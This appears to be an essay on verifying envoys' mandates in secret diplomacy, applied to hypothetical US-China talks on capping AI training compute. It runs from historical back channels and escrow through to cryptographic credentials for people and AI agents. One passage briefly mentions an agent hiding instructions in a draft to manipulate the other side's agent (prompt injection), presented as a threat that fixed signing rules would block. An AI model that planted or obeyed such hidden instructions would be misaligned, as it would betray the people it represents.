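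Even a perfect test result would not have revealed the larger danger to the Oslo agreement. Hamas and other armed groups that had no part in the talks continued their attacks after the agreement, and an Israeli opponent of it assassinated Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin. Arafat's control over his own negotiators had little to do with either.

Some envoys can pass a test using only the powers of their own office. Kobie Coetsee, South Africa's minister of justice, police and prisons, opened secret contacts with the imprisoned Nelson Mandela in 1985. He told President P. W. Botha only later, and Botha then authorised the contacts (Wanis-St. John, 2006, *Back-Channel Negotiation*). If Mandela had asked at the start for a better cell as proof of authority, Coetsee could have provided one without telling Botha, and this would have shown only that Coetsee controlled the prisons. Mandela would have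 learned more by asking for something outside Coetsee's department.

Coetsee might have failed that test in 1985 and passed it a few years later. Wanis-St. John notes that back-channel negotiators sometimes begin without official status and gain it once an agreement looks likely. A negotiator who breaks off contact after one failed test could therefore lose an envoy who was about to receive a mandate.

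Oman established itself as a go-between for the United States and Iran partly by helping to free prisoners. Iran arrested three American hikers near its border with Iraq in July 2009. Oman helped with bail, and Iran released one hiker in September 2010 and the other two a year later. American and Iranian officials began meeting secretly in Oman in July 2012, and their talks prepared the way for the interim nuclear agreement of November 2013.

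The hikers' releases were easy to observe and almost impossible to fake. They were good evidence that the Omanis could reach Iranians with power over prisoners, but much weaker evidence that those Iranians could agree to limits on nuclear work. Iran may also have had its own reasons for letting the hikers go. The American officials who went to Muscat in 2012 still had to find out what their Iranian counterparts were allowed to discuss.

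### Proposed tests for AI talks

The following tests are proposals, adapted from talks about hostages and wars to a subject in which companies control much of what happens.

**An agreed phrase in an official statement.** The Americans in Singapore could write down ten bland phrases that would fit into almost any answer about AI, and check that the Chinese foreign ministry had not used them in the past year. They would pick one at random, so that the researcher could not steer them towards wording already in a draft, and allow ten days for it to appear in a ministry statement. The group should agree on the exact Chinese words, because translation could easily make different phrases look the same or the same phrase look different.

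The phrase must not imply a policy. "Super intelligence" would be a bad choice, because a Chinese spokesman who suddenly adopted Trump's term would attract worldwide attention, and Beijing might refuse for that reason alone. A Chinese participant testing the American diplomat should ask for a phrase in a written Treasury statement, because Trump's spoken remarks vary too much for a match to mean much.

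If the phrase appeared, the Americans could infer that the researcher had reached someone who shapes the ministry's public language, who might be a minister or a friendly speechwriter. They would still not know whether the security agencies would accept a cap, or whether China's leaders had heard of one.

Once the US-China incident channel is working, the researcher could ask Beijing to send a routine notice through it on a day the Americans choose, containing a number the Americans have picked at random. An outsider would find this much harder to arrange than a phrase in a speech, because only the channel's operators can send a notice.

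The Americans in Singapore could not see the notice themselves. Someone in Washington would have to tell them it had arrived, so sending it would also test whether the diplomat's friend on the National Security Council staff has access to the people who run the channel. But if nobody reported a notice, the group could not tell which side had failed. The notice would also leave an official record, which reduces deniability. Its first line would have to say that it was a drill, because an official who mistook it for a real incident could start the kind of alarm the channel exists to prevent.

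A successful exchange would be good evidence that part of the Chinese government knew about the contact and had agreed to help, but it would not show whether that part had any say over training limits.

**A short delay to a planned release.** An envoy who claims that Beijing can restrain its laboratories could ask for one of them to postpone a model's release by three days. This comes closer than the other tests to what a cap would require, because a company would have to give something up when its government asked. But companies often delay releases for technical reasons, and an employee who knew about a delay could take credit for it. The Americans should therefore name the laboratory and the new date, after the laboratory has announced the original one.

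A delay is also a bigger sacrifice than a phrase, because customers may be waiting and a rival could release its own model first. The group could instead ask for a delay to a technical report, which would be a smaller sacrifice, but a friendly researcher at the laboratory might be able to arrange that without involving the government. A company that gives up three days as a favour might still resist a cap that lasted for years.

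These tests help to separate envoys who have backing from those who don't, but they are poor evidence of what the backers intend, because a government that only wanted to gain time could pass all of them.

These tests can also endanger the envoy. A Chinese researcher who asks an official to put words chosen by Americans into a public statement might be suspected of working for a foreign government. The Americans should let the researcher decline without treating the refusal as an admission of lacking authority. They should also offer to take an equivalent test, which might reveal that the diplomat's friend on the National Security Council staff cannot get a single phrase into a Treasury statement.

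## The case for guarantors, escrow and official endorsement

A researcher who cannot safely ask a ministry to use a phrase chosen by Americans may know someone both governments already trust. If that person could ask Beijing directly and report the answer, the researcher's own credentials would hardly matter. The governments could also leave signed texts or money with a third party, or confirm the result themselves. These methods make someone with more to lose than the envoy responsible for the proof, but they usually require more help from the envoy's government than a test of control, such as requesting a phrase, does.

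### Yahya Khan as guarantor

A guarantor is a third party, trusted by both sides, who vouches for an envoy's mandate. Yahya Khan, the president of Pakistan, did this in 1970 and 1971 for the United States and China, which had no diplomatic relations. In *Who Invited Whom?*, Rodman (1971) assembled the main documents for the White House. On 25 October 1970, President Nixon told Yahya in Washington that he would gladly send a senior envoy to Beijing and establish secret links. Yahya visited Beijing in November. On 9 December his ambassador, Agha Hilaly, dictated Premier Zhou Enlai's reply in the office of Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser. Zhou welcomed an envoy to discuss the removal of American forces from Taiwan, and said the answer came from Mao Zedong and his deputy Lin Biao as well as from himself.

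Zhou said that American messages had reached China from various sources, but this was the first proposal to come "from a Head, through a Head, to a Head". Nixon had spoken to Yahya in person, so no one between them could have invented the offer. Yahya also had good reason to report it accurately, because Pakistan needed the goodwill of both countries.

That spring Kissinger had tried a much humbler messenger, Ernst Winters, a professor working with UNESCO in Paris. Winters had contacts at the Chinese embassy there, where the Cultural Revolution had left a chauffeur and a switchboard operator more or less in charge. In early May Kissinger asked him to tell the embassy that he was ready for secret talks with a senior Chinese official. Kissinger had authorized the message, but the embassy had only Winters's word for that, and Kissinger later told Nixon that he had heard nothing back. The American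 invasion of Cambodia, rather than doubts about Winters, may explain the silence, since Burr (2002) notes that it disrupted other efforts to reach Beijing at the time.

A guarantor's endorsement is much stronger evidence of authority if the guarantor has spoken with the principal. In the earlier example, 300 of the 1,000 envoys have authority. Suppose that a guarantor who asks each principal directly vouches for 240 of the 300 and, because principals sometimes mislead guarantors, for 35 of the other 700. The probability that an endorsed envoy has authority is then 0.87. If the guarantor asks only the envoys, and vouches for 240 of the 300 and 490 of the 700, the probability is 0.33, hardly higher than after the envoy's own claim.

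### What a guarantor can get wrong

Even a head of state can leave a message unclear. Yahya told Nixon that when he had passed on an American request for secret links, the Chinese had asked whether Washington wanted a hot line like the one to Moscow, though Nixon had meant envoys. The two sides later relied more on written texts. In a record in the CIA's *Recent Messages Between US and PRC* (1971), Hilaly recalls that Kissinger gave him an unsigned note in an envelope on 16 December. Anyone could have typed it, so the Chinese had to rely on the people who carried it. When Zhou replied the following April in *Message from Premier Zhou Enlai* (1971), he asked Yahya to convey his words to Nixon "verbatim".

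A guarantor can also present a principal's message as his own judgement. In late April 1971 Kissinger asked Hilaly to have Yahya tell Zhou, as a personal view, that Nixon wanted to handle the negotiations himself, so the Chinese should not discuss them with any other American politician for the time being. Yahya passed this on as asked. The advice accurately reflected Nixon's wishes, but if Zhou took it for an independent assessment, he was treating Washington's own word as separate confirmation. A guarantor who does this often gives the other side reason to discount everything he says.

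Washington could check Yahya's report against another one. Nixon had also spoken to Romania's leader, Nicolae Ceausescu, who sent his vice premier to Beijing. On 11 January 1971 the Romanian ambassador brought Kissinger a message from Zhou that almost matched the one Yahya had sent, and Kissinger noted that it validated the Pakistani version. An error by Yahya or Hilaly would have been unlikely to reappear in the Romanian message. But parallel channels make a secret harder to keep. In May, when Nixon proposed a secret visit by Kissinger, he insisted on arranging it only through Yahya, so Washington could no longer check one channel against the other.

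Yahya risked being blamed for other people's mistakes. According to the State Department's official history, only Nixon, Kissinger and a few National Security Council staff knew about the use of intermediaries. Secretary of State William Rogers did not, so he could have unknowingly contradicted Yahya's message in public. Rogers nearly learned the secret in December 1970. Farland, the American ambassador, did not know what Nixon had asked Yahya to discuss, and he reported to both Rogers and Kissinger what Yahya had said about his talks with Zhou (Farland, 1970, *Telegram From the Embassy in Pakistan to the Department of State*). Someone wrote to Kissinger on one copy that "this cat is out of the bag" and warned him that Rogers might call with questions.

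If Nixon had disowned the offer after Mao accepted it, Beijing could easily have blamed the man who vouched for it. A guarantor with this much at stake should be hard to persuade. If vouching correctly gains 1 and vouching wrongly loses 10, the guarantor should vouch only when more than about 91 percent sure (10 ÷ 11). That caution makes the guarantor's word valuable, but it also means that a good guarantor may refuse to back a genuine envoy whose best evidence of authority is a minister's hint.

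The governments also come to depend on the guarantor. During the bloodshed in East Pakistan in 1971, Nixon did not want to pressure Yahya, and Kissinger wanted above all to protect the channel until he had visited China. A government that vouched for a compute cap might likewise expect the United States and China to overlook something in return, such as its purchases of restricted chips.

Zhou knew much more about Kissinger's mandate in July 1971 than the Singapore group knows about the researcher's. Nixon's message of 10 May authorised Kissinger to discuss the purpose, agenda and timing of a presidential visit and to begin an exchange of views. Nixon's message of 4 June also authorised him to make all the arrangements for the visit and to settle a joint communiqué. Even so, Kissinger reports in the CIA's *My Talks with Chou En-lai* that both the official who accompanied him on the plane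 and the marshal who met him at Beijing airport sought to confirm that Nixon was prepared to come. They also worried about why Kissinger had come in secret, and he wondered whether they thought he was ashamed to meet them.

### Deposit, certification and release in 1981

Escrow means placing something with a third party, who releases it when agreed conditions are met. The agreement that freed the American hostages in Iran used escrow because each side held what the other wanted and neither trusted the other to go first. The *Declaration of the Government of the Democratic and Popular Republic of Algeria* (1981), part of the Algiers Accords, sets out the exchange. Algeria, the mediator, published the terms on 19 January 1981, after the United States and Iran had formally notified it that they accepted.

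The United States first moved Iran's gold and other assets from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and Iranian deposits from the overseas branches of American banks, to the Bank of England. The Bank of England held them in the name of Algeria's central bank, the escrow agent. Once the 52 Americans had safely left Iran, the Algerian government would certify this to Algeria's central bank, which would tell the Bank of England to transfer everything immediately. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal (1986), which the two countries created to settle their remaining disputes, recounts that the bank received word of the departure on 20 January and then acted on its instructions.

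Either government could withdraw on 72 hours' notice until Algeria certified that the hostages had left. If Iran gave notice, the assets would return to the United States. If the United States gave notice, Iran could still get the assets by letting the hostages leave within the 72 hours. Without that rule, the United States could have cancelled the deal while the hostages were on their way to the airport.

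The method worked partly because Algerian officials could see whether the 52 hostages had left Iran. Compliance with a cap on training compute can't be confirmed at a single moment, because each side has to keep to the cap for years. A closer model is the security account that was also part of the Algiers arrangement. As Iranian money arrived from bank branches inside the United States, half went to Iran and half into the account, until the account held $1 billion. The account funded the tribunal's awards to American claimants, and Iran had to top it up whenever the balance fell below $500 million. It would close only when the tribunal's president certified that Iran had satisfied all the awards against it.

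That arrangement was still in use in 1996, when the two countries paid $70 million of a settlement under the technical banking agreement of January 1981 (Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, 1996). For a compute cap, each government could deposit money and forfeit part of it whenever inspectors found a breach. The deposit would have to be very large, because a government that thought a bigger model would give it a decisive lead might willingly forfeit a billion dollars, which is less than the cost of one large AI data centre.

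Governments could also deposit technical assets, such as a register of their most advanced chips or the passwords that let inspectors read a data centre's power meters. These are harder for the holder to check than gold. A bank could confirm that Beijing had delivered a register, but not that the register listed every chip.

Whoever holds the assets also needs protection from the courts. Otherwise, a company that objected to a compute cap might ask a judge in the holder's country to freeze the deposit. When the Dutch central bank and a second bank took on the security account, the Netherlands and Algeria granted them immunity from jurisdiction for this work (Tractatenblad, the Dutch treaty series, 1981).

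### Who authorised the deposit?

A deposit does not show that the depositor had authority to make it. In January 1981, President Carter proposed to send Iranian assets to London, where the Bank of England could count the gold without knowing whether he had the power to send it. American creditors of Iran had already obtained court orders against some of the assets, so Carter's attorney general had to establish separately that the president could override those orders. *Legality of the International Agreement with Iran and Its Implementing Executive Orders* (1981), the Justice Department's opinion, bases that power mainly on a 1977 law on economic emergencies.

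The Supreme Court considered whether the president had the power to carry out the deal only after Iran had released the hostages. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (Rehnquist, 1981), the court upheld the president's actions on 2 July, more than five months after the release. The United States still had until 19 July to transfer the deposits held inside the country. If the court had ruled the other way, Iran could have found that a president had promised money he had no power to deliver.

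An envoy who represents no one could also put money in escrow. Suppose the American diplomat in Singapore left a signed copy of the text and $1 million with a Swiss bank. The Chinese participants could confirm that the bank held both, but a rich supporter of AI safety might have provided the money, and the president might never have heard of the text. Escrow would be useful because the Chinese participants would know what they would receive if the diplomat's side broke its promise, but they still wouldn't know who had made the promise.

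### The double-blind proposal

A leader who wants a compute cap may not want to be the first to say so. Mukharji and Zeckhauser model this problem as a game between two hostile governments, each of which can propose negotiations or wait. If both propose, each gets 8 points. If only one proposes, the proposer gets 6 because it looks too eager, and the other gets 10. If both wait, each loses 1 and they play again, with the value of the next round reduced by 10 percent. Neither can credibly promise to wait forever, so Mukharji and Zeckhauser expect each to propose with a probability of one in three. Both governments then have a 44 percent chance of waiting in any given round, and each government's expected score from the game is 6.67 points.

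Mediators can remove the penalty for going first by making a double-blind proposal. The mediator writes a text and privately asks each side to accept or refuse it. If both accept, the mediator announces an agreement. Otherwise the mediator says only that there is none. A side that refused does not learn the other's answer, though a side that accepted can work out that the other refused.

Under this procedure, if only one government in the game said yes, it would be no worse off than if both had waited, and if both said yes, each would get 8. A government would gain nothing by refusing, because even if both were certain to agree in the next round, waiting would be worth only 6.2 (−1 + 0.9 × 8).

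The procedure fails if an envoy can say yes without meaning it. If the researcher in Singapore had no mandate and said yes to a cap of 10^27 operations, Beijing would learn from an announcement of agreement that the Americans had accepted the cap. It could then truthfully deny having approved anything and ask for a lower cap in official talks. The mediator should therefore count an answer only after the envoy's principal has confirmed it. The mediator should also offer very few texts, because a side that says yes to all of them learns the other side's answer to each one.

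### Initials, conditional signatures and public statements

In an official endorsement, the principal itself confirms the envoy or the result, publicly or privately. Negotiators can build up to this in stages, often beginning by initialling a text to fix its wording. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, initials count as a signature only if the negotiating states have agreed that they should.

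A representative can also sign *ad referendum*, meaning subject to confirmation. This becomes a full signature if the state confirms it. Until then the government can still decline, but it cannot quietly rewrite the settled text. This suits an envoy who is authorized to negotiate but not to commit, because signing this way makes clear that the state must still confirm. The researcher in Singapore could do less, because a private person's initials would show only that the participants had agreed on the words.

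Leaders sometimes make a similar reservation in public. After American and Chinese negotiators agreed in London in June 2025 on a framework for carrying out an earlier trade deal, Trump wrote that the deal was "done, subject to final approval with President Xi and me". This made it public that the negotiators had finished but the deal still needed the leaders' approval. Even an approved deal may not be carried out, though. About two weeks later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that rare-earth magnets from China had not been flowing as fast as previously agreed, and that the United States had held back some vital supplies in response, according to Fox Business' *Treasury secretary reveals 'peace deals' with China* (2025).

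The clearest endorsement is a public statement from each government describing the result in the same words, and the AI talks of 2026 have not produced this. In May, China announced the new AI dialogue as a formal outcome of the Beijing summit. Washington had still issued no parallel statement when the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* examined the plans some weeks later. Bessent had discussed AI in a television interview during the summit, but Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, reported that he described a protocol on best practices to stop non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. A Chinese official reading the two accounts could not be sure that they referred to the same plan.

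Bessent's own mandate is easier to trace. The Asia Society says the president gave him authority to lead the trade negotiations that the AI dialogue grew out of. It adds that the Treasury has not traditionally had a major role in AI policy and that his small staff will have to coordinate many other agencies. So he is a good source on whether the president wants the talks, but a weaker one on what the agencies that test AI models would accept.

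In September it was Washington that put the dialogue and the incident channel in writing, although the two governments still used different names for the talks. But Trump also said then that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He had therefore endorsed a way for the governments to warn each other but come close to ruling out the kind of limit the Singapore group wants. Bessent repeated the commitment to an incident channel in a prepared speech on 10 November, so it is better documented on the American side than anything said in May.

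After the Shenzhen meeting, the Chinese account promised greater cooperation on AI. The United States had not yet published its own account when Bloomberg wrote its report, which The Straits Times carried as *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Bessent was not entirely consistent when he described the rule on military decisions in an interview quoted by AsiaOne. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, and then spoke of "major" military actions and operations. A single drone's choice of target would fall under the first version of the rule but perhaps not the second.

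An outsider can reasonably treat a position as endorsed only if both governments have stated it in their own names. After Shenzhen, these positions include support for a dialogue on AI, closer cooperation and human control over AI in general terms, but not Bessent's military rule.

### A possible sequence for a compute cap

The Singapore group could combine these methods to find out whether both governments would accept its text, without requiring either to say so first. For example, Singapore's prime minister, who can speak directly to both leaders, could agree to act as guarantor.

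1. The two teams initial identical copies in English and Chinese. The text sets the cap at 10^27 operations, and an annex contains a short public statement for both governments to issue. The first page says that the initials bind nobody.
2. Each team takes a copy home. Within 60 days, each government sends the prime minister a sealed envelope through its embassy. A government that accepts the cap encloses the text, signed subject to confirmation, and a draft of the order that would bind its laboratories. A government that refuses encloses blank paper, so the arrival of an envelope reveals nothing.
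3. The prime minister speaks privately to each leader and asks whether the leader approved what is in the envelope, and who else at home would have to agree. If a leader does not confirm the contents, the envelope counts as a refusal.
4. On the sixty-first day, the prime minister opens both envelopes. If both governments have accepted, each receives the other's documents within the same hour, and both issue the agreed statement. If not, the prime minister destroys the documents and announces only that there is no agreement.
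5. Each government completes its remaining approvals and deposits its final order with the prime minister. The prime minister releases the two orders together, and only then does the cap take effect.

The signatories would need full powers only if the governments wanted a treaty. Digital sealing could replace the paper envelopes, but the private conversations are harder to replace because they prevent an unauthorised envoy from learning the other side's answer by submitting a false acceptance. That would otherwise be the easiest way to abuse the procedure.

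The main drawback is the political risk to leaders who accept. For up to two months, a foreign government would hold a signed document that their opponents at home could use against them, and a leak would end the leaders' deniability. A leader who feared this could insist on confirming in person and signing only on the last day. The governments would also have to trust the prime minister not to tell one of them what the other had answered. They could reduce that risk by giving the envelopes to a second guarantor, so that the person who hears the leaders' answers never handles the texts.

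In the invented estimate for Singapore, the chance that the researcher's offer was genuine and would hold was about 20 percent. If China's leader confirmed the text directly, the researcher's identity would no longer matter and the mandate would be certain, which would raise the chance to 42 percent. If the fixed deadlines also made the instruction more likely to last, raising that chance from 60 to 90 percent, the overall chance would reach 63 percent. Most of the remaining doubt would be about whether Beijing could make its laboratories comply. Releasing the two orders together would at least ensure that Washington did not restrain its own laboratories before Beijing ordered its laboratories to do the same.

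## Digital proof of a mandate, for people and for AI agents

Under the plan for a compute cap, Singapore's prime minister would speak privately to each leader. Both would have to be sure who they were talking to, but software can now imitate faces and voices well enough to make that doubtful. Beltran (2026), in *Southeast Asia's scammers' new disguise?*, describes a fake version of Singapore's prime minister that spoke to a man on a Zoom call and helped to cheat him of US$3.8 million.

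### Faked officials

In mid-June 2025 somebody opened an account on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, with the display name marco.rubio@state.gov. Using AI to imitate Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, the impostor contacted three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress, and left voicemails for at least two of them. These details come from a State Department cable to all its embassies and consulates, quoted in CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows*.

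The department thought the impostor probably wanted access to information or accounts, according to TRT World's *Rubio impersonator said to have used AI to contact foreign ministers*. But the impostor could have used the same voice to assure a foreign minister that a retired general spoke for Washington. Signal's encryption stops outsiders from reading messages, but the app lets users choose the name that recipients see, so encryption didn't prevent the impersonation.

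Two months earlier, a hacker whom security companies linked to Russian foreign intelligence had posed as a State Department official in messages to private Gmail accounts. The targets included think tanks and former State Department officials, the kind of people who attend Track 2 talks. The hacker cc'd a fake state.gov address and knew the department's naming conventions and internal documents well. Knowing a ministry's paperwork is therefore weak evidence that an envoy was sent by the ministry.

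The simplest defence is to hang up and ring back on a number obtained earlier. This would stop most impostors, including those who use no AI, like the man who passed as a Taliban leader in 2010. But it requires a known number and an official willing to answer, and a deniable contact may have neither.

### A signed mandate

A digital signature can be checked without recognising a face or a voice. The signer has two linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may know. Software combines the private key with a text to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that text. The check fails if someone changes even one digit of a cap in the text.

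The researcher in Singapore could carry a short file signed with a Chinese ministry's key. It might state that the holder of a certain public key may discuss limits on training compute and initial a text, but may not agree to one, and that this authority expires on 31 January 2027. The Americans would then ask the researcher to sign a random number with the matching private key. Without this second step, anyone who copied the file could use it. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the same weakness in many of the access tokens that AI agents use.

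The Americans would also need to know that the public key belongs to the ministry. The delegations to the official AI dialogue could exchange lists of keys in person. This would not commit either government to sending an envoy, but it would give later envoys a way to prove their mandates.

A ministry can end a mandate early by adding it to a signed list of withdrawn mandates, which the Americans would check before each session. It can also issue mandates that lapse after a few days unless it renews them. The Americans could also ask the ministry's server whether the mandate is still valid, but the server's operator would learn from each query that the talks were under way. The signed list avoids this problem if everyone downloads it in full. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem with internet logins, where the company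 that confirms a user's identity can track which services the user visits.

None of these methods reveals a change of mind that the ministry wants to hide. A government that has lost interest in a cap, but wants the Americans to keep talking, can leave the mandate in force.

One official with a key could also issue a mandate that the rest of the government would oppose. A threshold signature reduces this risk by dividing the key among several offices, so that a set number of them must sign together. Suppose five offices hold shares and any three can sign. Each of the three does part of the calculation, and nobody sees the whole key. If a thief had a 5 percent chance of stealing each share, independently of the others, the chance of getting at least three would be about 0.12 percent. The chance would be much higher if one technician looked after all five computers.

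The resulting signature looks like any other, so the Americans could not tell which three offices had signed. That matters if one of the two that did not sign supervises the AI laboratories. Separate signatures from each office would show who had agreed, but would also reveal who had not.

### Fixing a text without revealing it

A cryptographic commitment lets someone fix a text now and reveal it later. The simplest kind uses a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string of characters called a hash. Nobody can feasibly recover the text from its hash or find a second text with the same hash.

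The sender has to add a long random string to the text before computing the fingerprint. Otherwise, if the Chinese participants committed to one of fifty plausible caps, the Americans could compute all fifty fingerprints and see which one matched. For the same reason, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a specification for purchases by AI agents, requires a form of signature that includes randomness, so that nobody can identify a shopping basket by guessing its contents.

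Commitments could help verify claims of limited authority. An envoy who says late on the second evening that the ministry forbids any cap below 2 × 10^27 operations may have just made this up. If the envoy had handed over a commitment to the instructions on the first morning, opening it would show that the limit already existed then, and a ministry signature inside would show that it came from the ministry. The ministry might still have written a tougher limit than it wanted, for the reasons Schelling gave.

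A side that has made a commitment can still refuse to open it. If both sides committed to their lowest acceptable cap and the Americans opened theirs first, the Chinese side could read it and then refuse to open its own. Leaving both texts in escrow would prevent this.

### Proof for one recipient only

An ordinary digital signature is poorly suited to a back channel because anyone who sees it can verify it. If the American diplomat leaked the researcher's signed mandate, Beijing could hardly deny having issued it. *Designated Verifier Proofs and Their Applications* (Jakobsson, Sako and Impagliazzo, 1996) describes a way to convince only one chosen person. With this method, the ministry proves only that either the mandate is genuine or the ministry knows the diplomat's private key.

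The diplomat knows that nobody else has that key, and so concludes that the mandate is genuine. A journalist who receives the same proof can't conclude this, because the diplomat could have used the key to produce the proof without help from Beijing.

The method uses a trapdoor commitment, which lets the holder of one private key change the committed value afterwards. The diplomat's private key is a number *x*, and the public key is *y* = *g*^*x*, where *g* is a number everyone knows. Every result is replaced by its remainder after division by a large prime *p*. To commit to a value *w*, the ministry picks a random number *r* and sends *c* = *g*^*w* × *y*^*r*. It opens the commitment by revealing *w* and *r*. Without *x*, nobody can feasibly find another pair of numbers that gives the same *c*.

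This is easy for someone who knows *x*. Suppose *p* = 23, *g* = 2 and *x* = 3, so that *y* = 8. A commitment to 5 with *r* = 4 gives *c* = 18. The diplomat can open the same 18 as a commitment to 7 by claiming that *r* was 7. This works because powers of 2 repeat every eleven steps modulo 23, and 5 + 3 × 4 and 7 + 3 × 7 leave the same remainder when divided by 11. Real keys are hundreds of digits long, so outsiders cannot find *x* by trying every number.

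The ministry signs the mandate itself with a kind of signature that nobody can check without the ministry's cooperation. If the ministry's private key is *k* and the mandate, written as a number, is *m*, the signature is *s* = *m*^*k*. The proof has four steps.

1. The diplomat picks two secret random numbers, *a* and *b*, and sends the ministry the question *v* = *m*^*a* × *g*^*b*.
2. The ministry uses its private key to calculate the answer, *v*^*k*. It sends only a commitment to this answer, made with the diplomat's public key.
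3. The diplomat reveals *a* and *b*, and the ministry checks that he formed the question properly.
4. The ministry opens the commitment. The diplomat checks that the answer equals *s*^*a* × (*g*^*k*)^*b*, which he can calculate from *a*, *b*, the signature and the ministry's public key, *g*^*k*.

If the signature were false, the ministry could not have committed to the right answer in step 2, because it did not yet know *a* and *b*. This convinces the diplomat that the signature is genuine.

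Suppose a journalist insists on choosing *a* and *b* herself and has the diplomat pass messages between her and the ministry. He could deceive her without contacting the ministry. In step 2 he would send her any commitment he liked. Once she revealed *a* and *b*, he would calculate the answer she expected and use his private key to open the commitment as that answer. He could do this even if the signature were false, so she can't conclude from a correct answer that the signature is genuine. Jakobsson and colleagues also give a version in which the ministry sends the whole proof as one file, with no questions and answers.

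This makes it much easier for a cautious leader to supply proof. In the earlier example of 1,000 envoys, so few would bring a written credential that the lack of one was hardly any evidence against an envoy. Suppose instead that half of the 300 with authority would bring a deniable proof, and that one of the other 700 has a stolen key. The probability that an envoy has authority would then be over 99 percent with a proof and about 18 percent without one. These figures are also invented, but they show that more people have to be willing to give proof before the lack of it is strong evidence against an envoy.

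The feature that protects Beijing also makes it harder for the diplomat to persuade Washington. The friend on the National Security Council staff, like the journalist, would have to take the diplomat's word. One remedy is to address the proof to a group. Jakobsson and colleagues show how to combine several people's keys so that the trapdoor works only if all of them cooperate. The proof would then convince both the diplomat and the friend, since each would know they had not helped to forge it, but it would not convince an outsider, because the two could have forged it together.

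### Stolen keys, honest recipients and ordinary leaks

Anyone who stole the ministry's key could issue false mandates until the ministry noticed and withdrew it. A thief who stole the diplomat's key could send the diplomat convincing proofs of mandates that did not exist, so the diplomat has to protect that key as carefully as the ministry protects its own.

A recipient's good reputation can weaken deniability. If everyone believes that the diplomat would never forge a proof, a leaked one will convince them even though the diplomat could have forged it. Jakobsson and colleagues propose encrypting the proof so that only the recipient can read it. *Efficient Designated Verifier Signatures* (Saeednia, Kremer and Markowitch, 2003) describes a later scheme in which nobody else can check a signature unless the recipient takes part.

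The recipient can also cheat by giving up the ability to forge. If the diplomat and an American intelligence agency generated his key together and each kept half, neither could forge a proof alone, so a genuine proof would convince the agency as well. Jakobsson and colleagues suggest requiring recipients to prove that they know their whole key when they register it, in a setting where they cannot communicate with anyone else. Beijing would want to supervise that registration, or have a guarantor do so.

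The method assumes that nobody has complete control over the recipient. It also does not protect against pressure on the signers. A minister who signs under threat produces the same signature as one who signs willingly, and so does a minister who never told the leader about the talks. Requiring several offices to sign makes secret pressure harder but not impossible.

A deniable proof makes the contact no easier to deny than it was before the ministry supplied the proof. Most leaks don't involve cryptography. A hotel bill, a photograph or a participant's diary could show that the Singapore meeting took place, and a journalist could publish the story without a mathematical proof. Beijing could truthfully say that the diplomat could have forged the mandate, but the public might still believe the diplomat.

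### AI agents with mandates

The two teams in Singapore could let their AI agents, programs that pursue a goal with little supervision, exchange drafts overnight. If the agents had a text ready by morning, each team would want to know whether the other's agent had permission to agree to it.

South and colleagues propose three signed files, or tokens. One identifies the user and another the agent. The user signs the third, which links the first two and can state what the agent may do, when the permission expires and where to check whether the user has withdrawn it. In one of their examples, a hospital's agent and an insurer's agent settle a patient's claim. Unless each checks whom the other represents, a third agent could pose as the hospital and submit false claims.

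An agent's permissions need to be more exact than a diplomat's usually are. South and colleagues consider instructions in ordinary language too ambiguous to enforce by themselves, so they would have an AI model turn them into fixed rules for the user to approve. "Accept any reasonable cap" is too vague to become such a rule, but "Initial no text with a cap below 2 × 10^27 operations" is exact enough that conventional software could block the agent's signature on anything lower. The block would hold even if the other side's agent hid instructions in a draft to manipulate this one (prompt injection).

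A fixed rule helps less with a twenty-page annex on inspections, which a person would have to read. But people who receive too many requests for approval stop reading them, according to the NIST post. A team that received forty drafts overnight might easily approve one out of habit.

The law on what AI agents can commit their users to is unsettled. South and colleagues discuss a case in which Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot, but the judge held the airline responsible. They think verifiable permissions would reduce disputes about whether an agent only appeared to have authority. For agreements between governments, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties refers to a "person" who represents a state, so a government would presumably have to confirm anything its AI agent signed.

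### Mandates for shopping

Signed permissions for AI agents are most developed in commerce. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) calls them mandates. A user who will not be present for a purchase first signs an open mandate, which sets limits such as a budget and contains the agent's public key. When the agent finds something suitable, it signs a closed mandate for that one purchase and presents both. The specification does not allow an AI model to run the screen on which the user gives consent. It also bars an agent from presenting an open mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected, so that the agent cannot use one permission for two purchases.

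Negotiations over a compute cap could follow the same pattern. The open mandate would permit any cap between 10^27 and 3 × 10^27 operations, and the closed one would contain the final text. In a purchase, payment companies can check the budget, but in Singapore the Americans would check the limits themselves and discover how much further the Chinese agent could have gone. A guarantor could check them instead and report only that the text was within the limits.

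AP2 also doesn't suit deniable talks, because its designers wanted evidence that nobody could disown in a dispute. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets secure-login standards, says Mastercard's Verifiable Intent serves a similar purpose by giving merchants and banks portable proof of what a user approved.

*Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a system that would check people and AI agents against the same record of an organisation's permissions. Just before each act, it would confirm that the permission was still current, count the act against an overall limit, and only then issue a single-use credential. Overall limits would be useful to a government with several envoys. It might permit two of them, meeting Americans in different cities, to trade the same concession, but want to make only one such trade.

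### What is in use

Digital signatures and the login standards on which South and colleagues based their proposal are in everyday use. The newer systems for AI agents are at a much earlier stage. Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance in April 2026 (*We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). As of late July, *AP2*, a guide from the software company Lumar, listed only early pilots. The FIDO Alliance has set up a separate group on how users can safely delegate tasks to agents, with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI.

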